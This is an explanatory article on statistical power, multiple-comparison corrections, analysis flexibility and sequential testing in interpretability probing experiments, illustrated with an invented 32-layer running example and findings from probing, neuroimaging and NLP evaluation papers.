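# Statistical power, multiple comparisons and sensitivity analysis in interpretability experiments

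## What a probing study measures and where its choices enter

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, while most other evaluation examines only its outputs. One of its standard tools is the probe, a simple classifier or regressor trained to predict some property from the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. If the probe still predicts the property on texts it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing first flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations revealed syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Later probes targeted truthfulness, deception and whether a model is about to answer correctly.

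A probe's score shows only that information is present in a form that this kind of probe can detect, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to think carefully about what follows from that. The network may not use the information, and the probe may have picked up something less interesting than the intended property. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the activations at the end of a programming task scores 0.881 (chance is 0.5) at predicting whether the model's code will pass its tests. But prompt length alone scores 0.657, so the study also removes the part of the activations that prompt length linearly explains.

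### From text to score

In *No Answer Needed*, for example, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's activations predict, before the model starts answering, whether its answer will be correct. They gave six open models trivia questions and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each question, which yields one vector per question at each recorded layer. They then let each model answer, compared its answer with the reference, and labelled the question 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not.

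Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average vector of the correctly answered questions, μ_true, and that of the others, μ_false, and draws the line between them:

w = μ_true − μ_false

For a new question with activation vector h, and with μ as the midpoint of the two averages, the score is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

A high score means the activations resemble those that came before correct answers. The authors summarise the scores on held-out questions by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn correct case scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers, reached 0.804 on trivia.

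Logistic regression is the other common probe. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives its plain form, ŷ = σ(w · h + b), where training finds the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the researcher treats every ŷ above 0.5 as a prediction of "correct", the probe's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right.

Almost every step in a probing study involves a choice, and some of these choices affect the results considerably. One is which layer to probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B using 10,000 trivia questions set aside for that purpose. For questions about which country a city is in, layer 30 would have been best, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.732 at layer 14. The choice of metric matters too. The layer-14 probe, which was trained on trivia, had an accuracy of only 55.1% on the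 city questions despite its AUROC of 0.732, probably because a classification threshold that suits trivia does not suit the city questions. If the minimum acceptable score were 0.6 on either metric, the probe would pass on AUROC and fail on accuracy.

Researchers also choose how to define the label. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) labelled a question by the model's single most likely answer in some runs and by a majority vote over five sampled answers in others. Switching to majority voting raised the linear probe's average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.85 for the small general model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76 for its mathematical counterpart, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

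For each main choice, the table lists options researchers use and the setting in an invented study that serves as the running example.

| Choice | Options in use | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Trivia, city locations, arithmetic, competition mathematics, code | General-knowledge questions, each in 10 paraphrases |
| Label source | One answer; majority of 5 answers; share correct among 50 | One answer, checked against a reference |
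| Layer | Every layer; every second or fourth | All 32 |
| Token | Last token of the question; one of the closing tokens of the prompt; a token some way into the answer | Depends on extraction method |
| Averaging | None; mean over tokens | Depends on extraction method |
| Scaling | Raw values; standardised values; effect of prompt length removed | Depends on extraction method |
| Probe type | Difference of means; logistic regression; small neural network | Logistic regression |
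| Regularisation (a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small) | None; one of several strengths | One fixed strength |
| Split | 90/10; 80/20; 5 folds; 50 random splits | One fixed split, by base question |
| Seed | One; several | 5, for probe training |
| Metric | Accuracy; AUROC; rank correlation | Accuracy |

With two options for each of these eleven choices, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 specifications, or complete routes from data to reported score. Real searches can reach similar numbers even when nobody is trying to be exhaustive. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for every combination of layer, closing token of the prompt and regularisation strength. With eight strengths, a 28-layer model and five candidate tokens, that makes 1,120 probes for a single dataset and label. They followed good practice by picking the best probe on validation data and using the test set once, and they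 note that their probes are sensitive to token position.

### The running example

A researcher probes a 32-layer model for whether its coming answer is correct, with three extraction methods, an extraction method being the rule that turns activations into the vector a probe reads. One takes the raw activations at the last token of the question. Another takes the mean over all the question's tokens. The remaining method takes the last token again but rescales each dimension to mean zero and unit variance. The researcher trains every probe five times, with five seeds that fix the starting weights and the order of the training examples. So there are

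32 layers × 3 extraction methods × 5 seeds = 480 fitted probes

and, once the researcher averages over seeds, 32 × 3 = 96 combinations of layer and method. Each of the 96 could end up in an abstract as the finding.

Each base question has 10 paraphrases, which all go in either the training set or the test set, so the test set contains no reworded training questions. The researcher balances correct and incorrect answers, so chance accuracy is 50%. They also set the smallest accuracy worth detecting at 60%, which is a judgement about what would be interesting or useful.

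### Error rates, worked through

Suppose the test set holds 100 base questions, with only one wording of each for now because the simplest formulas assume independent cases. If one probe at one layer gets 60 of the 100 right, does that count as a finding?

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the activations carried no information. People often misread it as the probability that the activations carry no information. Here it is the chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.028. By convention, the researcher declares a result positive if the p-value is below 0.05, which here requires a score of at least 59.

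That rule can produce two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a score of 59 or more from a layer that carries nothing, and it happens 4.4% of the time. A false negative is a score of 58 or less from a probe whose true accuracy is 60%, the smallest interesting effect, and it happens 38% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists, which here is 100% − 38% = 62%. A null result from this design would therefore be only weak evidence that the effect is absent.

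A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty in the units of the score. For 60 right out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Intervals computed this way would contain the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect to an effect nearly twice as large as the researcher was looking for.

Published averages can hide intervals far wider than that. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that when the model gpt-oss-20b reasons at length, a small neural network used as the probe partly recovers a signal that a linear probe loses, with an average AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64. The linear probe did better on two of the three datasets in that average, MATH and GSM8K. The neural probe's whole advantage comes from the third, a test set of 30 questions from the mathematics competition AIME, where it scores 0.858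 and the linear probe 0.375. According to the paper's accuracy figures, the model solves 28 of the 30 questions of AIME 2025, so the probes have only two failures to distinguish from successes, too few to choose between kinds of probe.

The coin-toss calculation works only for simple scores and independent cases. A permutation test makes weaker assumptions. The researcher shuffles the labels among the questions to break any link between activations and correctness, then trains and scores the probe again, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If 27 of the shuffled runs reach 60% or more, the p-value is (27 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.028, where the added ones count the real run. Each shuffled run must repeat every step of the real analysis, including any step in which the researcher picked a layer.

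All of this concerns one test, but the running example has 96. If no layer carried any information, a false positive rate of 4.4% would still produce about four positive combinations on average. If the 96 tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 99%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is lower, but a few "significant" layers would still be unsurprising in a network that holds nothing of interest. Statisticians have several corrections for this, all of which require the number of tests.

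### The garden of forking paths

That number can be hard to determine. A researcher who runs all 96 tests and reports the best result knows it was selected from 96. But Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the same problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, chose the hypothesis before seeing the data, and wasn't searching for a significant result.

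Gelman and Loken write T(y; φ) for the outcome of a test on data y under a set of analysis choices φ. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. In fishing, the researcher computes the outcome for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do neither and instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), whose choices depend on the data. Different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test. A p-value describes what would happen under other possible data, so its calculation should include the tests the researcher would have run on those data. They concede that criticising a paper for analyses nobody performed may seem unfair, but answer that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this way of reasoning.

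Their illustration is an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its problems concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. One hypothesis about the world corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and researchers choose which one to test based on the data, without realizing it.

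Probing offers the same latitude. Suppose that the researcher in the running example plots the activations at a few layers, sees that correct and incorrect answers separate at layer 20, and trains one probe there. The researcher ran only one test, but would have chosen layer 12 if the plot had looked different. The researcher also has to decide how to treat answers of "I don't know". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count them as incorrect, and report that an earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues left refusals out. Both rules are defensible, but the choice can affect the result. These answers sit at the far negative end of the correctness direction, so counting them as incorrect probably makes the two classes easier to separate. A researcher can choose between the rules in good faith even after seeing a disappointing score. This choice is part of preparing the data, before any test. *Forking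 paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a later post on Gelman's blog, also locates the problem there.

The risk from flexible analysis grows when trying another option takes little time or money. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, observes that recruiting human subjects is expensive enough to discourage endless reanalysis, while trying another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and pennies and often goes unreported. She ran one behavioural experiment on language models under 2,430 specifications and got effects from strongly negative to strongly positive. She studied how models respond to prompts, and probing studies at least tend to use held-out test sets, but her point about cost applies to probing too. Trying another probe takes little time once the activations are stored. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 160 hours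 of GPU time for their experiments, most of it to collect activations, but training a probe on stored activations took under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

Some researchers fix their analysis choices early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), another study of whether activations predict correctness, set its detector and thresholds before any data existed, and its analysis code was finished before the data were examined. One comparison still needed repair, because earlier versions of a combined probe had compressed the activations together with the surface features of the text.

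Gelman and Loken write that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. An AUROC of 0.80 on tens of thousands of trivia questions fits these conditions, unlike an accuracy of 60% on 100 questions.

### How neuroimaging met the same trouble

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a response to a stimulus. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead fish in the scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified some voxels as responding. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so even at a threshold of one in a thousand, about 130 would pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues complained that investigators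 often skipped the correction for this. When they applied a correction, the active regions vanished, as Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, given random weights and fed 300 film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, at p < 0.05. The paper predicts that a correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, as it did for the fish. A probe on the same random network also scored above chance. This is a different problem, and it calls for a comparison with randomised networks.

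The salmon shows what happens when one analysis contains many tests, but results can also depend on which analysis researchers choose. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 independent teams the same scans and the same nine hypotheses, all set in advance. According to a later reanalysis, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, and each hypothesis was a yes-or-no question about activity in a particular brain region. The teams reached different answers, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues concluded that flexibility in analysis can substantially affect scientific conclusions. They called on researchers to perform and report several analyses of the same data.

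It is debatable how much of that disagreement was legitimate. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, name three avoidable pitfalls that contributed to the spread in studies of this kind, which suggests that some of the 70 routes were worse than others. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, ran 24 typical fMRI pipelines on the same 1,080 participants without using separate teams, so that others can study what the pipelines themselves contribute. Probing researchers can copy that design with little extra work, since the 96 combinations in the running example are already a small version of it.

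People who accept all of this still disagree about what a probing study should do. Some think researchers should fix the sample size, the main test and the tolerable error rates before anyone looks at the activations. Others reply that replicating a large effect on new data and other models does more to establish it than any formal correction. A third group takes a view close to the recommendation of the 70-team study, that researchers should run every defensible specification and publish the full spread of results. Still others think the comparison is the weak point, and that a probe's score means little until researchers have run the same analysis on a system that certainly lacks the property.

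## The case for fixing sample size and error rates in advance

Researchers who favour formal planning first point out that a small study can settle little. In the running example, the test on 100 questions has a power of 62%, so it would often miss the effect the researcher was looking for.

A positive result from the same test is also less trustworthy than it looks. The test's threshold of 59% is 9 points above chance. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 55%. The test then detects the effect only 24% of the time, and whenever it does, the measured effect is at least 9 points, although the true effect is 5. The threshold alone causes this exaggeration, because only samples that score high by luck pass it. Statisticians call the exaggeration a Type-M error (M for magnitude), and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type-S error (S for sign). If journals publish mostly significant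 results, most of the effects that readers see will be exaggerated.

More test questions reduce both problems, but the researcher has to choose the number beforehand. Someone who checks the p-value after every batch of questions, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, will eventually get a significant result even from activations that carry no relevant information. A plan therefore fixes four quantities: the smallest effect worth detecting, the false positive rate α, the power 1 − β and the number of test items n. Any three determine the fourth. The usual choices are 5% for α and 80% for power.

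### How common low power was in language research

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) made this argument for natural language processing in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They collected papers that claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks. For each test set, they estimated the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference a design detects with 80% power. The table compares some of their estimates with the average improvement the papers reported.

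| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average reported improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimate that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements had adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant. Because most of the papers reported no significance test, Card and colleagues based these estimates on a regression that predicts how often two models agree.

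A separate check gives some reason to trust the method. On the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 19 submissions beat the previous best on validation data by enough to have at least 80% power on the test data. Of those, 14 (74%) improved significantly on the test data, close to the predicted share.

### One probe against chance

For a single probe, the calculation needs only one formula. Let p₀ be chance accuracy and p₁ the smallest accuracy worth detecting, with q₀ = 1 − p₀ and q₁ = 1 − p₁. If the activations carry no information, the score on n independent questions varies around p₀ with standard deviation √(p₀q₀/n). To hold false positives at α, the researcher puts the cut-off k at

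k = p₀ + z_α √(p₀q₀/n)

where z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. If the true accuracy is p₁, the score varies around p₁ instead. It clears the cut-off with probability 1 − β if the cut-off lies z_β standard deviations below p₁:

k = p₁ − z_β √(p₁q₁/n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [(z_α √(p₀q₀) + z_β √(p₁q₁)) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

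With a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645, and with 80% power, z_β is 0.842. For 60% against 50%,

n = [(1.645 × 0.500 + 0.842 × 0.490) / 0.10]² ≈ 153

This is an approximation, because a probe can only get a whole number of questions right. In an exact binomial calculation, 153 questions give 76% power, and 158 are enough to exceed 80%.

The formula divides by the square of p₁ − p₀, so the required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting 55% takes 617 questions, and detecting 52% takes about 3,860. A researcher who already has a fixed test set can instead solve the formula for the effect size. With 100 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 percentage points.

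All of these numbers are counts of independent questions, so ten paraphrases of one question do not count as ten. They also apply only to a single test, and the stricter thresholds used for many tests require more questions. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, correcting for 666 comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect at n = 100 from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

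### Two probes on the same questions

Many probing claims are comparisons, for instance between two layers or between logistic regression and a small neural network. When both probes classify the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which probe is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of questions that only probe A gets right, and c the number that only probe B gets right, the test statistic is

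χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the two-sided 5% level. Suppose only A is right on 8% of questions and only B on 5%, so that the probes disagree on 13% and differ by 3 points. On 1,000 questions the expected counts are 80 and 50, which give χ² = 900/130 ≈ 6.9. Card and colleagues print the formula with proportions in place of counts. In that form it gives 0.007 here whatever the sample size, so anyone who copies it has to multiply by n.

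Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the matching sample size:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ_D² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy and σ_D² is the variance of the question-by-question difference between the probes, which equals the share of disagreements minus δ². In the example, σ_D² = 0.13 − 0.03² ≈ 0.129, so

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.129 / 0.03² ≈ 1,130

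With about 555 questions, the expected counts would fall right at the significance threshold. The study would then have only about 50% power, because roughly half of all samples would be less favourable than expected.

If each probe had its own set of questions, the two variances would add. With accuracies of 82% and 85%, the researcher would need about 2,400 questions per probe, or 4,800 in all. With accuracies of 60% and 63%, which are nearer to chance, the number rises to about 4,100 per probe. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 model comparisons on a public leaderboard.

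Pairing reduces the required sample size more when the two systems agree more often. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, treats a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another, measured on the same number of items. In the comparisons behind the smaller gain, the two versions disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items. Probes at neighbouring layers probably agree on most questions too. If so, detecting a fairly small difference between them takes few questions.

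Standard software makes it easy to underestimate the sample size needed for a paired comparison. For two systems with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the calculators G\*Power and R's pwr return 736 items per group. A common textbook adjustment for pairing multiplies this by one minus the correlation, which gives 515. Kotawala shows that this adjustment leaves out the variance of the second system and that the correct number is 1,028.

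### What has followed in model evaluation

Power analysis was slow to catch on. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, included it but described it as rarely used in the field, in contrast to psychology and clinical trials. Four years later, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wrote a guide for people who run evaluations of large language models. His formula has the same shape as the one above but separates two sources of noise:

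n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies across questions, the σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Sampling more answers per question can partly make up for having too few questions. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

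Some evaluations now publish their minimum detectable effects. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, lists one for each benchmark, such as 0.008 for a benchmark on patient instructions and 0.087 for one called N2C2. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for testing the fairness of language models, gives them for its planned sample sizes, with about 0.28 standard deviations for 100 pairs of prompts and 0.45 for 40 pairs.

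Researchers may calculate the sample size they need and still not follow the calculation. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a pilot study found that 55 pairs per model were needed to detect an effect on quality scores and 92 cases per group to detect one on correctness. The pilot recommended 72 pairs, which was enough only for the scores.

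Kotawala applied the calculation to the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 11 of 40 comparisons had too few items to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. One pair of models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with an approximate p-value of 0.049. That difference is nominally significant, but the benchmark had only about half the items needed to detect it with 80% power. Kotawala adds that an underpowered comparison does not show that the two models are equal.

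Power calculations are less useful after the results are in. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the observed effect because the answer only restates the p-value, and Kotawala concedes that the same is true of the leaderboard diagnostic when it is applied to a single pair. One example from interpretability research is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which compares human ratings of machine-written and human-written names for a model's internal concepts, then simulates its power to detect the contrast it observed. The simulated power is above 99% with about 20 rated concepts, which suggests that the sample was large enough for the overall comparison, but a planned study would have run the simulation before collecting the ratings.

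### Estimating power by simulation

Power formulas cover only standard designs. For other designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulating data in which the effect exists and counting how often the planned test detects it. Here is the procedure for testing one probe against chance.

1. Choose the test and the threshold that the real study will use, here a one-sided binomial test at 5%.
2. Describe how the data would arise if the effect were real. Here, the probe classifies each question correctly with probability 60%.
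3. Pick a number of questions n and draw one artificial set of results.
4. Run the test on it and note the p-value and the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the previous two steps, say, 10,000 times. The share of runs with a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power.
6. Repeat everything for other values of n and other plausible effects.

The same runs also give the expected exaggeration of a significant result, which is the average estimated effect across the significant runs divided by the true effect.

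To estimate the power of a comparison between two probes, the researcher assigns probabilities to both being right, only A being right, only B being right, and both being wrong. Card and colleagues consider a test set of 500 items on which two models agree 90% of the time and differ in accuracy by 2 points, so one model alone is right on 6% of items and the other alone on 4%. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

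The hard part is choosing realistic inputs. Card and colleagues suggest using validation data, earlier published results or, failing both, default assumptions, and they recommend computing power for a range of values. In a probing study, the researcher can usually estimate both the difference and the rate of agreement from a validation set. But if they also used that set to pick the layer or the regularisation strength, they will overestimate the difference and plan for too few questions. The simulations take minutes on a laptop, and they can cover the whole analysis, including the choice of layer.

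### How much data a probing study needs

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a method specifically for probes. It compares two configurations, each made up of a task, a network that supplies the activations and a probe. The researcher first runs a pilot study on a small dataset and records each configuration's performance, R₁ and R₂. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the pilot if R₁ and R₂ are almost equal, to make sure, because there may be no difference to find.

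Otherwise, a bound from learning theory converts the gap into a training size. Take a probe that comes from a finite class F of possible classifiers and has the best accuracy in that class on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true accuracy falls short of the best in the class by no more than

√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

Zhu and colleagues set this equal to half the gap. If each probe is within half the gap of the best it could be, the ranking of the two should hold up with more data. Solving for n gives the recommended training size:

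n_train = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / (R₁ − R₂)²

They split their data 4:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the whole dataset is 1.5 times this size.

They then checked the recommendations by simulating power. They trained the probes with several seeds, repeatedly drew samples from the test results, ran McNemar's test on each sample and counted how many gave a significant result. One comparison was between BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. The probes had to tell whether a sentence was in the past or present tense. A test set of 1,024 items was too small to separate the two reliably, but 4,096 items, with 16,384 for training, gave a power above 80%. For an easier comparison, between BERT and a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text, 256 test items were enough.

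The recommended training sizes were far larger and much less stable. For BERT against GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot. The largest came from a pilot with a gap of 0.9 points, while the gap in the other pilots was between 3 and 5. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so it magnifies noise in the pilot.

The preprint also appears to miscount the classifiers in its theory. A logistic regression on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has 769 weights, counting the constant, and the computer stores each as a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values. Because the weights vary independently, the class contains (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ classifiers, but the preprint gives its size as 2³² × 769. Correcting the count raises the logarithm in the formula from about 48 to about 17,000. The smallest pilot in the comparison with the damaged BERT led to a recommendation of about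 22,000 training examples. A recalculation with the larger class, which does not appear in the paper, gives about 7.9 million, many times the size of any probing dataset the paper lists. The version that Zhu and colleagues published in the Findings of ACL 2022 could use a different count.

With the larger count, the bound is too loose for planning. Even at 65,536 training examples, it would allow a shortfall of 72 points, which rules out almost nothing on a task where guessing scores 50%. The simulated power results don't depend on the bound, because they come from the probes' test predictions. A researcher can still run a pilot, simulate the test at several sample sizes and collect enough data to reach sufficient power.

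### Training size and test size

In these experiments, the training set was always four times as large as the test set. Increasing the test set from 1,024 to 4,096 items therefore also increased the training set from 4,096 to 16,384, so the gain in power combines the effects of both increases, which a study plan should separate.

The size of the training set affects how good the probe is, while the size of the test set affects only how precisely the researcher can measure its accuracy. With few training examples and thousands of dimensions, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training data and do poorly on new questions, even if the layer contains the information. At a true accuracy of 60%, the 95% interval is about 8 points either side of the score with 158 test questions and about 3 points with 1,000.

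Suppose a probe trained on 200 questions has a true accuracy of 54%, and training it on 5,000 would have raised that to 60%. Scoring the weaker probe on 10,000 test questions would measure its 54% accuracy precisely but would not show that more training data could add 6 points. To see whether training data is the limit, the researcher can train on a quarter, a half and all of the training set and compare the validation scores. If accuracy is still rising at the full size, the probe needs more examples. When the total number of questions is fixed, a larger test set leaves fewer for training and validation. With 1,000 base questions, for example, a test set of 158 leaves 842.

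The sample-size formulas above concern only the test set. They treat the trained probe as fixed and do not account for how much its accuracy would change with another training sample or seed.

### Claiming that a property is absent

Sometimes the claim of interest is negative, for example that a layer does not represent whether the coming answer will be correct. A non-significant test cannot establish such a claim. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models (p = 0.77), with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. The paper therefore calls the result inconclusive and does not count it as evidence against the effect. In a comparison with a minimum detectable effect of 34.9 points, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* estimates an effect of 27.6 points and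 says that an effect of that size "can neither be shown nor ruled out".

An equivalence test is designed for negative claims. The researcher assumes that a meaningful effect exists and tests whether the data rule it out. Before seeing the results, the researcher has to set a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. In the running example, the margin is an accuracy of 60%. The researcher rejects the hypothesis that the probe's true accuracy is 60% or more if a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would score as low as the observed result less than 5% of the time.

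With 158 test questions, the plan can cover every outcome in advance:

- If the probe gets 90 or more right, it performs above chance.
- If it gets 84 or fewer right, its true accuracy is below 60%.
- If it gets between 85 and 89 right, the study has not settled the matter.

This design has about an 80% chance of supporting the negative claim if the true accuracy is 50%, and about the same chance of detecting an effect if it is 60%. A stricter margin requires more questions, about 615 to show that accuracy is below 55%.

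For two probes, the researcher rules out a meaningful difference in each direction by checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 3 points and probes that disagree on 13% of questions, this takes about 1,240 questions if the probes are equally accurate.

Zhu and colleagues could have used such a test. When they compared logistic regression with a small neural network on detecting swapped words, about 16,400 test items did not give enough power to tell the probes apart, and they concluded that there was no difference. The average observed gap with that many items was 1.3 points, and they had not set a margin for judging whether a gap that large was negligible.

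A successful equivalence test covers only the probe the researcher trained. If a logistic regression trained on 842 questions scores reliably below 60%, a different kind of probe, or one trained on more data or at another token, might still score higher. The result supports the claim that this probe, with this much training data, does not recover the property to a useful degree, which is weaker than the claim that the layer does not represent the property.

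## The case for large effects and repeated measurement over formal corrections

Formal power calculations come from fields such as medicine and psychology, where another observation often means recruiting another person. A researcher working with probes can often run another thousand questions through the model overnight. Paul Bogdan, a psychology and neuroscience postdoc who moved into interpretability, argues from this difference in his summer 2025 post, *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*. He advises researchers who get a p-value of 0.02 to collect more data and aim for p < 0.001. He thinks formal power calculations are almost certainly unnecessary in interpretability, though the concept of power can be useful informally.

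### Why 0.02 is weak evidence

His argument rests on how p-values are distributed when an effect is real. In a study with 80% power, 26% of the significant p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and about two-fifths fall below 0.001. If there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so 80% of the significant ones fall between 0.01 and 0.05. A p-value in that range occurs in about 21% of studies of a real effect and 4% of studies with no effect, a ratio of 5 to 1. For p-values below 0.01, the ratio is 59 to 1.

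Bogdan also cites replication attempts in psychology. Studies whose main effect had a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, while those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated 28% of the time. These rates may not carry over to interpretability, where Bogdan sees little reason to manipulate a p-value when researchers could easily settle the question with more data. Vaccaro thinks the same ease of collecting data makes unreported reanalysis tempting.

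In the running example, a probe that gets 60 of 100 questions right has a p-value of 0.028. The simplest correction for testing all 96 combinations of layer and extraction method divides the 5% threshold by 96, so the p-value would have to be no higher than about 0.0005. A researcher following Bogdan would instead test the same probe on 400 more questions. If its true accuracy is 60%, the p-value for all 500 will typically be around 0.000005, which passes with or without the correction. If the layer carries no relevant information, the score will probably fall back towards 50%.

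The same arithmetic weakens the case against correcting. Reaching 80% power takes about 420 questions at the corrected threshold, compared with about 153 for a single uncorrected test. If more questions are easy to obtain, the researcher can use the larger sample and still apply the correction.

### Testing as the data come in

Collecting more data because the first result was borderline is a form of optional stopping, which an ordinary p-value does not account for. Bogdan thinks it is fine to test after every new data point as long as the threshold is strict. By his figures, someone who runs a t-test after each of up to 100 data points and stops once p < 0.05 gets a false positive about 12% of the time. He says a threshold of 0.01 keeps the overall false positive rate at about 5%.

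The 12% looks much too low. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated exact false positive rates for yes-or-no outcomes, such as a probe's right and wrong answers. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), which closely reproduces their table, gives a rate of 22.7% at the 5% threshold and 5.6% at the 1% threshold over 100 looks at a fair coin. Bogdan's t-test is closer to the case of normally distributed measurements, where the rates are about 37% and 10%. Four evenly spaced looks would be enough to produce roughly 12%. Bogdan's advice to use a stricter threshold is sound, but for some data 0.01 is not strict enough.

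In clinical trials, researchers make repeated looks at the data safer by fixing their number and timing in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a scenario in which ten unadjusted looks raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. A threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%. To detect a probe accuracy of 60% with 80% power, a single two-sided test needs about 194 questions. A study with ten looks at McPherson's threshold, one after every 25 questions, needs up to about 250, but it averages only about 155 if the accuracy really is 60%, because a clear effect ends it early.

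A researcher who wants to look after every question can keep a running product:

1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply by 1.2 whenever the probe gets a new question right, and by 0.8 whenever it gets one wrong.
3. Declare the result positive if the product ever reaches 20.

The factors compare how likely each outcome is at 60% accuracy and at 50% (0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5). If the probe is guessing, the expected product stays at 1, because 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Such a product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false positive rate stays at or below 5% however long the researcher continues. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% takes about 150 questions on average to reach 20. If the true accuracy is below 55%, the product tends to shrink and the probe will usually never pass.

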